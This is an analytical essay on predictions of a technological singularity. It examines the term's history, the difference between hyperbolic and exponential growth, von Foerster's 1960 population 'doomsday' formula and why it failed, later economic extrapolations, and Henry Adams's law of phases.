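# Predictions of a technological singularity, and the claim that it would leave human institutions unable to react coherently

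## What a singularity prediction claims

A technological singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes so fast, or goes so far beyond human intelligence, that human affairs cannot continue as before. Some authors mean a pace of change that nobody could follow, others mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than their makers, and a few mean a literal singularity in an equation. Many have given dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts the singularity for 2045. In February 2026 an essay by Cam Pedersen proposed a different breaking point, at which people lose the ability to decide together what to do about machines.

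### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly. The best-known early use of the word for human history is second-hand. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, a memorial article on his friend, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", a point after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

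That one sentence is the whole report. It appears in a passage about von Neumann's conversation, just after his worry that people might some day stop caring about abstract science. Ulam was paraphrasing, gave no date for the talk and did not make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer about the first draft, Ulam (1957) said that he had a deadline to meet and wrote it in haste. So readers can't infer much from the exact wording. In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every value, which is wilder behaviour than growing towards infinity, but nothing in the sentence shows that either man meant the term strictly.

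The worry about acceleration is older than the term "singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of long-range technology forecasts, traces this worry back to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction.

Vinge gave "singularity" a specific meaning. The earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* is his column in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, though Vinge later remembered using the term on a panel in 1982. He wrote in the column that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his complaint was that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to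 hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge thought he and von Neumann meant different things. In von Neumann's version, ordinary progress gets too fast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) held that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

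The black-hole comparison has caused some confusion because it can refer to two different parts of a black hole. At the centre, in the words of Stephen Hawking that the Long Now Foundation quotes, the laws of science and our ability to predict "would break down". Further out is the event horizon, the boundary from behind which no light returns. Vinge's column referred to the centre, while Kurzweil prefers the horizon. These two men did most to spread the idea of a singularity, and neither was predicting that anything would become infinite. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, said that the metaphor was never about a point of infinity, only about how hard it is to see past a certain boundary. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained the mathematical sense as a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything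 becomes infinite".

### Four claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and a partisan of one of them, sorted them into three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim.

He called one school *accelerating change*. Its core claim is that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, so people are wrong to expect the future to bring roughly as much change as their own past did. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions, including AI, fairly precisely. Kurzweil is the leading advocate.

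Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on the brain, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version adds that nobody can predict what a mind cleverer than their own would do, so everything after the first superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable. For example, to predict the next move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

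The statistician I. J. Good coined the term *intelligence explosion* for a loop in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The core claim is that such a loop is possible. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process produces minds vastly more powerful than ours before it reaches any physical limit.

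Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support each other but the strong versions conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099 and past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting a world that, on the strong event-horizon view, nobody can predict. They are also assuming that the old pace holds, whereas on the strong intelligence-explosion view it jumps as soon as research runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion views are also in tension, because the claim that the self-improvement loop ends in superintelligence is itself a prediction about what happens beyond the horizon.

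Authors can mostly avoid the conflict by holding the weaker versions, as Kurzweil does when he calls seeing past the horizon "difficult rather than impossible". The Deep Blue example also proves less than it seems to, because someone who cannot guess the machine's next move can still safely bet that it will win. Absolute unpredictability looks like the least defensible of the strong claims. Yudkowsky's complaint still serves as a warning about evidence, since a chart of falling chip prices bears on whether change is accelerating but hardly at all on whether a machine can design a better machine.

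The claim about institutions is a fourth one, which Yudkowsky does not list. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, puts the singularity at the moment "when humans lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines". The idea has precursors in fiction. In a 1989 story by Marc Stiegler, also cited in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, technology changes so fast that "the effort to keep up with the change will overwhelm us".

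The claim that institutions would be unable to react coherently does not follow from the other three. Whether an institution copes depends on its response time, which runs from a change in the world to a measure taking effect and includes noticing, agreeing, deciding and carrying out the decision. Accelerating technology outpaces institutions only if their response time does not shrink along with it, and institutions also use new technology, which could shorten it. Governments respond to earthquakes that nobody forecast, so unpredictability alone does not prevent a response. In an intelligence explosion, institutions' ability to cope would depend largely on how long the self-improvement loop takes and whom the machines work for. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists society's ability to understand and respond among the things that self-improving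 AI might outpace, but he presents this as a danger and does not derive it from his equations.

A failure of institutions to react coherently would not imply a singularity either. It could happen while machines improve at a steady pace, if enough institutions misread the situation or worked against each other. Pedersen makes the same argument when he calls the actual capabilities "almost beside the point". The claim about institutions therefore needs separate evidence about how institutions behave.

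### Growth with a pole and growth without one

Most singularity dates come from extending a curve, and two kinds of curve matter.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account growing at 1% a year, which doubles about every 70 years. Moore's law, with a doubling time of 18 months, is the same kind of growth. It feels different because it doubles 33 times in fifty years, a roughly ten-billion-fold increase.

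Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that shrinks towards zero, fast enough for the formula to become infinite at a definite date. The simplest case is

x = k / (t_s − t)

where t is the time, k is a constant that sets the scale, and t_s is the date at which the bottom of the fraction reaches zero. That date is the pole. In the table below k is 100 and the pole lies at year 100. The exponential starts from the same value and doubles every 50 years.

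| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic, 100 / (100 − t) | Years until the hyperbola next doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.00 | 2 | 25 |
| 75 | 2.83 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 87.5 | 3.36 | 8 | 6.25 |
| 93.75 | 3.67 | 16 | 3.125 |
| 99 | 3.95 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.00 | no value | none |
| 150 | 8.00 | −2 | none |

At year 50 the two columns agree, and an observer with only those two readings could not tell the curves apart. The hyperbola doubles each time the distance to the pole halves. Its doublings take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, which add up to 100, so an endless series of doublings fits inside one century. The curves differ in their feedback, because each doubling of the exponential quantity doubles the amount it adds per year, while each doubling of this hyperbolic quantity quadruples that amount. Ord writes the general case as a growth rate proportional to A^r, where A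 is whatever is growing. An r of 1 gives an exponential, and any r above 1 produces a pole.

A shrinking doubling time is not enough to show that progress will reach infinity at a finite date. Ord's counterexample is a quantity A that grows at a rate proportional to A × log A. It grows as an exponential of an exponential, faster than any ordinary exponential. Its doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series has no limit, so the curve has no pole and stays finite at every date.

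An exponential curve alone can't give a date for the singularity, because it has the same shape at every point. The writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection to Kurzweil's charts in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, arguing that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted such a curve in 1800, he would have found the steep part arriving just then. Kurzweil granted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but he replied that the level still matters. He gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A few thousand scientists cared when it grew from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, but the doubling from 10 million to 20 million ten years later changed the world.

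That seems right, but the date now depends on a threshold that the forecaster has chosen on other grounds, such as the computing power of a human brain. The curve only converts that threshold into a year. Because the growth is exponential, a tenfold mistake in the threshold shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or about five years if each doubling takes 18 months. Exponential growth does not reduce the effect of a mistake about what happens when the threshold is reached.

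Pedersen chose a hyperbola because its formula, k / (t_s − t), contains a date, t_s, at which the curve goes to infinity. Anyone who fits this formula has therefore assumed that such a date exists before looking at any data. The fitted date deserves attention only if the hyperbola describes the data better than an equally simple curve without such a date.

The predicted date is not a forecast that something will become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the quantity will really reach infinity; they expect the model to stop matching reality some time before t_s. Past its pole, the formula returns minus two, as the last row of the table shows, which is impossible for a number of people or papers. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent work on AI research also treats "infinite progress in finite time" as the point where the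 model breaks down. The paper, written a month before von Foerster's date, notes that the world population remains finite.

The growth stops for different reasons in different cases. For population, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) suggests that the length of a human life sets the limit, so growth has to leave the curve once the pole is about one lifespan away. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the physicists Johansen and Sornette interpret the pole as a transition to some new behaviour, which is smoothed out in practice and may begin well before the pole's date.

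Felten doubted that hyperbolic models are much use, because he thought virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the comments that population had once grown at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. Christiano's argument is stronger for the past, and he agreed that the growth rate cannot keep rising for ever. A hyperbola may describe a long stretch of history well without showing how that pattern will end. Strictly, a pole at t_s implies only that the present pattern must fail before t_s. That will happen, whether through collapse, a gentle levelling off or something nobody has seen before. A forecaster who wants to say more has to add what will happen instead.

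### What a prediction has to state

To be checkable, a prediction must have an outcome, a deadline, and a resolution criterion. The resolution criterion is an observation, stated in advance, that would show the prediction to be true or false.

Singularity predictions are often precise about dates but vague about the rest. In 1993, Vinge noted that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, so he gave a fixed window of 2005 to 2030 to avoid "relative-time ambiguity". He defined the event as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, but did not say at which tasks, compared with which humans, or who would judge. Vinge (2010) mentions friends asking whether the world was on schedule. He told them he still thought so, and it is hard to see what measurement could have changed his answer. His 2005 talk came closer to a test by listing symptoms of a singularity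 that isn't coming, including large software projects failing and demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law. People can look for those symptoms, though he attached no numbers to them.

Kurzweil's version is less specific, because his 2005 book, as quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, defines the singularity as "a future period" of very rapid change. A single year is then only a point in a gradual process, and a forecaster still has to specify what should be true by the end of that year. Business leaders have been even less specific. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Elon Musk declared in February 2025 that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in June that we were past it. Neither remark included a test that could have shown it to be wrong.

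In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Michael Bess thinks such vagueness can't be fixed. He calls grand stories of this kind "neither verifiable nor falsifiable", because one would have to stand outside history to check them. That may be true of the story as a whole, but its parts can be checked. For example, a referee can determine whether a machine passed a specified test by a specified date.

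Some of the four claims are much easier to test this way than others. To test accelerating change, one need only name a quantity and compare its doubling time at two dates. For an intelligence explosion, one could measure whether the interval between successive systems shortens when each is designed by the one before without human help. The event horizon is harder to test, though a worsening record among experienced forecasters would be some evidence for it. To test the institutional claim, one would look for the absence of a coherent reaction, meaning a response that comes in time, rests on a correct picture of the situation, and is not cancelled by what other institutions do. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as "in time". A law that takes effect three years after the practice it regulates is late only relative to some deadline, so anyone who predicts that institutions will fail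 has to name the deadline beforehand.

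## Dates taken from population and economic growth

The most exact date predicted for any singularity, 13 November 2026, was calculated from population figures. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a short article in *Science*, set out the calculation. All three worked in the University of Illinois's electrical engineering department. The day has passed without incident, but later forecasts based on economic output use nearly the same equation, so the reason this one failed matters for them too.

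### The 1960 formula

The paper's model starts with a, the number of people that an average person adds to the population each year, births minus deaths. If a stays fixed, the population N obeys dN/dt = a·N and grows exponentially. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because animals in a crowded place compete for food. The resulting S-shaped curve levels off, and it fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles reasonably well.

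Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people were different because they can talk to each other. Creatures that communicate can form coalitions, and once the coalitions are large enough the whole population acts as a single player in a game against nature. More people then make a stronger player, with better protection from hazards and better living conditions. So the authors let a rise with N. (They called a the "productivity" of an individual, which is confusing, since it has nothing to do with economic output.) In symbols:

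a = a0 · N^(1/k)

dN/dt = a0 · N^(1 + 1/k)

Here a0 and k are constants to estimate from data. The solution of the second equation is

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

This is a hyperbola with an added exponent, k. When k = 1, it is an ordinary hyperbola. K sets the scale, and t0 is the pole, which the authors named "doomsday".

To get numbers, they searched out 24 estimates of world population in encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and dropped any they suspected of being copies of one another. They then used least squares, which picks the constants that make the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible:

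- t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

With k so close to 1, the growth rate is almost proportional to the population. At any date it equals k divided by the number of years left, which makes 1.5% a year in 1960, 3.7% in 2000 and 10% in 2017. The doubling time is always about half the time left. (The article prints a factor of 0.445 here, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

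The fit looked impressive, with a typical gap of about 7% between curve and data. The paper claimed that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his own day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It put its own accuracy at about ten years, on the grounds that it extrapolated only 4% beyond the last observation.

That percentage is misleading because it compares 69 years of calendar time with two thousand, when the relevant measure on a hyperbola is the number of doublings ahead. According to the formula, world population doubled fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, and would double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

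The choice of 13 November was partly a joke. The fit gave 2026.87, which could be any day from 12 to 15 November 2026, but the 13th is a Friday and was also von Foerster's birthday. The physicist Victor Yakovenko calls the choice a joke for this reason in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Kosmo's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), an Austrian news article, cites a *New York Times* report from the time to say that von Foerster picked a symbolic day from within the margin of error. He may have chosen the decimals to suit his birthday too, since two decimals can take a hundred values and an unadjusted fit would match it only about once in a hundred tries. The exact day makes little difference, because an error of 5.5 years either way stretches from May 2021 to May 2032.

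"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" predicted that food technology would keep up with population, as it had for a hundred generations, and that our great-great-grandchildren would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. Using the paper's figure for the Earth's land area, 52.7 million square miles, there would be about 62 trillion people, with roughly two square metres each, one day before the formula gives an infinite population. Standing room, at five people to the square metre, would run out some two hours before that point. Almost all of the catastrophe falls at the very end of the curve, which is the least trustworthy part.

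### Thirty years ahead of schedule

*Science* printed two batches of letters about the article in 1961, according to Umpleby's list of publications in *Papers on World Population*. According to Kosmo, demographers mainly objected that the doubling time cannot shrink without limit, since a pregnancy takes nine months. They were right, and biology would have kept the population from following the curve well before the final nine months. The highest national birth rates on record are a little over 50 per thousand people a year. Even if nobody died, the population would grow by about 5% a year at that rate, and the formula's growth rate passes 5% in 2007.

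Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot replied to their critics in 1962 in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection gives what would follow if a pattern continued, while a forecast claims that it will continue. The subtitle of the 1960 article contains an "if", which suits a projection, but the article also contains the sentence "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", so its critics had reason to read it as a forecast.

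For a long time the population data seemed to go against the critics. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin checked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and found population ahead of the predicted curve. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 update in the same journal was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Readers can repeat the check by putting dates into the formula. The counts below are rounded United Nations estimates, except the last, which is the World Bank's.

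| Date | Years to the pole | Formula (billions) | Count (billions) | Count against formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 66.87 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% above |
| Start of 1975 | 51.87 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 12% above |
| Start of 1987 | 39.87 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7% above |
| Start of 1994 | 32.87 | 5.6 | 5.6 | equal |
| Start of 2000 | 26.87 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 11% below |
| Mid-2023 | 3.37 | 54 | 8.06 | 85% below |

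The table also resolves a small disagreement. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the historian Alan MacEachern dates the loss of accuracy to around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) has population still ahead of schedule in 1994. Both describe the point at which population fell behind schedule, and whether a given year falls before or after that point depends on whose counts one uses and for which month.

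Population fell below the formula's curve about thirty years after its growth had stopped being hyperbolic. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, but Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster*, puts the peak of the actual rate in the early 1960s, within a few years of the formula's publication. That peak was a little above 2% a year, compared with 1.5% in the formula at that point, so population built up a lead that took decades to disappear. The total was still "ahead of schedule" in 1975 and 1987, although the acceleration was already over. A departure from hyperbolic growth therefore shows up earlier in the doubling time than in the total population.

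IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the equation was more accurate than many demographic projections in the 1970s and 1980s. This was partly luck, because the equation started too low and rose too steeply, and the two errors partly cancelled for about thirty years.

### What bent the curve

In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, explains that population growth had sped up over the previous centuries mainly because fewer people, especially children, were dying. Once child mortality is low, it cannot fall much further, so that source of acceleration runs out. People then began to want fewer children, and had fewer. In surveys, people almost everywhere now say they want about two.

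Von Foerster and his colleagues had proposed something similar, though they expected it to require deliberate control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a constant level. They argued that choosing the level was secondary to the harder problem of keeping it constant. Since nobody wanted to shorten lives, the mechanism had to act on births. In 1960 that meant cutting the birth rate to about half, or the average family to slightly more than two children. Their suggestions included legislation, heavy taxes on larger families and one-way space travel. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported at the time that von Foerster, a father of three, did not believe the literal prediction and thought such taxes comparatively painless.

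The world's birth rate has met the target set in von Foerster's article and is now slightly less than half of what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The population is still growing because the fall took decades, people live longer, and past growth left many adults of childbearing age. Some governments intervened, most harshly China's with its one-child policy, but no world body ever ran a "peoplo-stat", the article's proposed mechanism for controlling population. Most of the change came from couples deciding for themselves. Gibbs quotes Cohen as saying that von Foerster "didn’t allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". That is slightly unfair, since the article ends with a plea for smaller families, but von Foerster and his colleagues did not foresee that families would shrink without a peoplo-stat.

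When the predicted date arrived, people still disagreed about how seriously von Foerster and his coauthors had meant it. The economist Javier Birchenall argued in *Science* in 2026 that von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he had mistaken a temporary demographic pattern for a timeless law. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Luis Rocha objects that this misses the irony. Rocha had discussed the article with von Foerster, and recalls that it was meant to show the futility of extrapolating a system that adapts, and to urge action before finite resources halted growth. The text supports both readings. Its tone is plainly mocking, but it presents the fit, the error bars and the boast about Charlemagne as results, and its equation leaves out adaptation.

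Birchenall gives the same warning to those who now fear an empty planet. He writes that if the whole world had Japan's present rate of natural decrease, 0.77% a year, the last human would disappear on 5 May 3108. (At a constant 0.77%, about two million people would still be alive on that day, so he must have used some other rule, but this doesn't affect his warning.) Tiroler Tageszeitung reports that he applies the warning to AI too, saying that current rates of progress may be real and important without leading to endless acceleration.

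A wrong prediction might still have been useful if it changed what people did. Researchers debated this at a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, held to mark the day. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* gives the researchers' favourite examples, acid rain and the ozone layer, where warnings came with mounting evidence of damage and a way to prevent it. The 1960 article also offered a remedy, but birth rates fell in countries where hardly anyone can have read it, and nobody at the conference is reported to have credited it with the fall.

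### A peak in place of the pole

Yakovenko returned to the question in 2025 with much better data, from 10,000 BCE to 2023. To test whether the growth is hyperbolic, he plotted 1/N against time. If N is a hyperbola with k = 1, the plot is a straight line that slopes down and reaches zero at the pole.

Yakovenko found a straight line steep enough to match von Foerster's only from about 1700 to 2000. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew roughly exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then gradually quickened along a curve with a pole in the year 3130. Around 1693 the line bends, the speed of growth roughly quadruples, and the new line has a pole in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the bend to the Industrial Revolution and the move to fossil fuels. As support, he notes that carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000, by about 17.7 parts per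 million for each extra billion people. That relation is suggestive, but two quantities that both rise steeply over the same three centuries will usually correlate fairly well. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) also dates the start of industrialisation to about 1700, using a different statistical method that assumes human history had to pass six "hard steps".

The break at 1700 contradicts the claim that Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday. On Yakovenko's figures, a ruler with perfect population records from before 1700 would have put doomsday in 3130, more than a thousand years too late. Von Foerster's data looked like one continuous curve because his ancient numbers were low. His formula gives 95 million people in the year 0 and about 190 million in the year 1000, while Yakovenko's fit gives roughly 190 million and 340 million. By 1700 the two agree,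 at about 580 million.

After 2000 the counts leave the straight line, and 1/N flattens out instead of reaching zero. To describe this Yakovenko replaced the distance to the pole, (t_s − t), with √((t_s − t)² + τ²), where τ is a time that rounds off the corner. The population becomes

N = C / √((t_s − t)² + τ²)

with t_s = 2030, τ = 32 years and C = 2.63 × 10^11. The pole turns into a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, after which numbers fall to 5.82 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects something very different. Its medium projection has growth continuing into the 2080s and a peak of around 10.3 billion.

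Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its peak closer and that his date is roughly compatible with its low scenarios. A peak earlier than the UN's is quite possible, but his particular curve is much harder to believe. Because (t_s − t) is squared, the decline has to mirror the rise, and the peak has to come exactly where the pole was. Both features come from the choice of formula, and there are no data from after the peak to test them. The symmetry would also require the world's population to shrink by about 75 million a year on average between 2030 and 2062. Around 60 million people die each year now, so even allowing for more deaths as populations age, births would have to fall almost to zero or some catastrophe would have to strike.

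Yakovenko's population peak may already be too low. Kosmo puts the number of people alive on 13 November 2026 at about 8.3 billion, which is above that peak. The difference isn't decisive, because Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. But his curve also has growth slowing to 0.3% a year by that date, and the recent counts suggest a rate more than twice as high.

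A more general difficulty with estimating a pole from population data is that a later date can fit about as well if the exponent is larger. Johansen and Sornette, in their 2001 study of population and finance, tried poles in 2030, 2040 and 2050 and found best-fitting exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. All three fitted the data up to 2000 tolerably. *End of the world in 2026?*, a worked demonstration of the 1960 model, finds that a pole in 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also gives a reasonable match. Yakovenko replies that the counts since 2000 rule out the 2040 and 2050 poles, but this holds only if the curve rounds off in the way his formula prescribes.

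### From people to output

Von Foerster's coalitions were a sketch of a mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more careful one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), using population estimates that reach back a million years. Kremer argued that everyone can use an invention at no extra cost, so if each person is equally likely to have a good idea, technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also argued that for most of history, better technology meant more food, which let the population grow until income per head was back near subsistence, so population followed technology. Together, these claims imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which is the 1960 equation with k = 1.

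Kremer also tested the mechanism without fitting a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the inhabited world into regions that had little or no contact. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the largest populations should have ended up the most advanced. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa were the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania, as expected. This is better evidence for the mechanism than any curve fitted to ancient population figures, but it covers only a handful of regions, which also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

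Kremer's model also allows for the break. The loop from ideas to food to people and back to ideas works only as long as richer people have more surviving children. In the twentieth century they began to have fewer, and the extra output raised incomes instead. Around 1960 the doubling time of the world economy also stopped shrinking, as one would expect if the supply of new inventors had been driving the acceleration. Machines such as tractors could replace physical labor but not inventors. On this account, the change in family size removed the prospect of an economic singularity as well as a demographic one, but the economic one could return if machines took over the inventing.

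Several people have nevertheless used economic data to estimate when growth would become infinite. Johansen and Sornette fitted curves to population, world output and stock-market indices, and found them compatible with a common critical time of 2052, give or take ten years. They noted that population growth had already peaked and took this as the start of the transition. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His main improvement was to add random shocks to the growth equation, so that it produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. The median date at which output becomes infinite was near 2047. Roodman read the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than recent steady growth suggests, and he showed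 that adding natural resources to the model could turn the explosion into a collapse. Growth in recent decades had also been slower than his equation predicted, much as population growth had been after the 1960s.

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, another economist, had described two million years of similar estimates as three long periods of exponential growth rather than a hyperbola. The periods were based on hunting, farming and industry. Growth in each was roughly a hundred times faster than in the one before, and each multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next began. Hanson suggested that a fourth mode on the same pattern could arrive within the next century, with a doubling time measured in days. He called the suggestion weak, and it is, since it rests on only two past transitions. Even in this fourth mode, growth would jump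 to a new rate and stay there rather than rise to infinity at a particular date.

### What the old numbers can bear

A hyperbola and a series of exponentials look much alike when plotted over many thousands of years. On a hyperbola the growth rate rises continuously, whereas in Hanson's scheme it holds steady for long stretches between jumps. Telling them apart requires good figures for the centuries in the middle, which nobody has. No one counted the world's people in the year 0 or the year 1000. Historians worked backwards from scattered tax rolls, settlement sizes and guesses about how many people the land could feed, and then interpolated. A twofold difference in the early numbers was enough to turn Yakovenko's two regimes into von Foerster's single curve.

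The small scatter in the 1960 fit should have worried von Foerster and his colleagues, because an average gap of 7% is far smaller than the real uncertainty about ancient populations. Much of the close match probably came from almanacs and encyclopedias agreeing with each other, even after the team had removed the obvious copies.

Figures for ancient output are weaker still, because they are partly derived from the population figures. Hanson's series came from the economist Brad DeLong, who had no records of prehistoric income and inferred it largely from how fast population was growing. Early output and early population are therefore not independent evidence of acceleration. Nor are the nearby poles of von Foerster's 2026, Yakovenko's 2030, Roodman's 2047 and Johansen and Sornette's 2052 independent evidence, because all four rely on overlapping data and on the same burst of growth between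 1700 and the 1960s.

That burst of faster-than-exponential growth is well documented, and its cause seems fairly well understood: more people, with better technology, kept more of their children alive, until they chose to have fewer children. The records show that growth accelerated for a few centuries and then stopped accelerating. They are too poor to show that growth had followed a single law since antiquity, and only such a law would have justified extrapolating the curve to a date.

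## Dates taken from lists of historical turning points

Other forecasters use major historical turning points instead of population data. They measure the gaps between these events and find that the gaps get shorter. If each gap is a fixed fraction of the one before, the gaps shrink to zero at a definite date, as doubling times do in hyperbolic growth, and the forecasters take that date as the singularity. That step is mathematically sound, so the dispute is mostly about which events belong on the list and who decides.

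### Adams's law of squares

Henry Adams, the historian who had based a law of acceleration on coal, made a calculation of this kind in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated 1 January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He borrowed the idea of a phase from physical chemistry. Water turns abruptly from ice to liquid to steam, and Adams believed human thought changes direction just as abruptly. He described a Religious Phase from the earliest people to about 1600, a Mechanical Phase that began with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, an Electric Phase that was just starting, and an Ethereal Phase in which people would think in pure mathematics.

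To work out how long each phase would last, he first tried the fall of a comet towards the sun as a model. He gave it up because comets speed up far too slowly to match the forces at society's command, which by his reckoning had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. He settled on a "law of squares" taken from electricity, by which the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. If the Mechanical Phase took 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Religious Phase had taken 300², or 90,000. The Electric Phase would take √300, or about 17 years, and the Ethereal Phase about four, which would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

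Adams also tried a Mechanical Phase of 400 years and called the effect on the last term negligible. The term's length does stay between four and five years, but the end date moves to about 2025. The table applies his rule to four pairs of dates. Adams worked out the second and fourth himself. The other two use dates he mentioned as possible: 1870, when the dynamo came into use, and 1500, when the change of phase began.

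| Mechanical Phase | Length (years) | Electric Phase (years) | Ethereal Phase (years) | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 270 | 16.4 | 4.1 | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 300 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 1921 |
| 1500–1900 | 400 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 1924 |
| 1600–2000 | 400 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 2024 |

Adams's predicted date shifts by 103 years if the end of the Mechanical Phase moves by a century, but by only three if the start does. In effect, the law adds 20 to 25 years to an end date he chose by judgement. If he had chosen 1870, the law would have put the limit of thought almost two decades before he wrote the essay.

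The law has two worse problems. First, the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so someone counting in months gets an Electric Phase of 60 months, or five years, and an end in 1905. Counting in decades gives an end in 1978. Second, repeated square roots shrink towards one, not zero, so the series ends only because Adams named no more phases. After the Ethereal Phase would come phases of about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then roughly one a year for ever.

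He was fairly relaxed about the 1921 date, commenting "It may well be!" and leaving physicists to find a better formula. He was also unsure what would follow, and suggested either a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces.

### The Countdown chart and Modis's milestones

The best-known modern version is the "Countdown to Singularity" chart in Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Each point is a major event in the history of life or technology, plotted by how long ago it happened (horizontal axis) and the time until the next event (vertical axis). Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, comes from computing power; he did not calculate a date from the chart.

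Kurzweil published several versions of his list of turning points. Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, writes in his 2018 re-analysis, *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, that the source of the events in one version remains obscure. Another version uses milestones compiled by Theodore Modis, a forecaster with a background in physics who became Kurzweil's most persistent critic. *Making AI Inevitable* points out that much of Kurzweil's data came from Modis and that their long quarrel is about which curve to draw.

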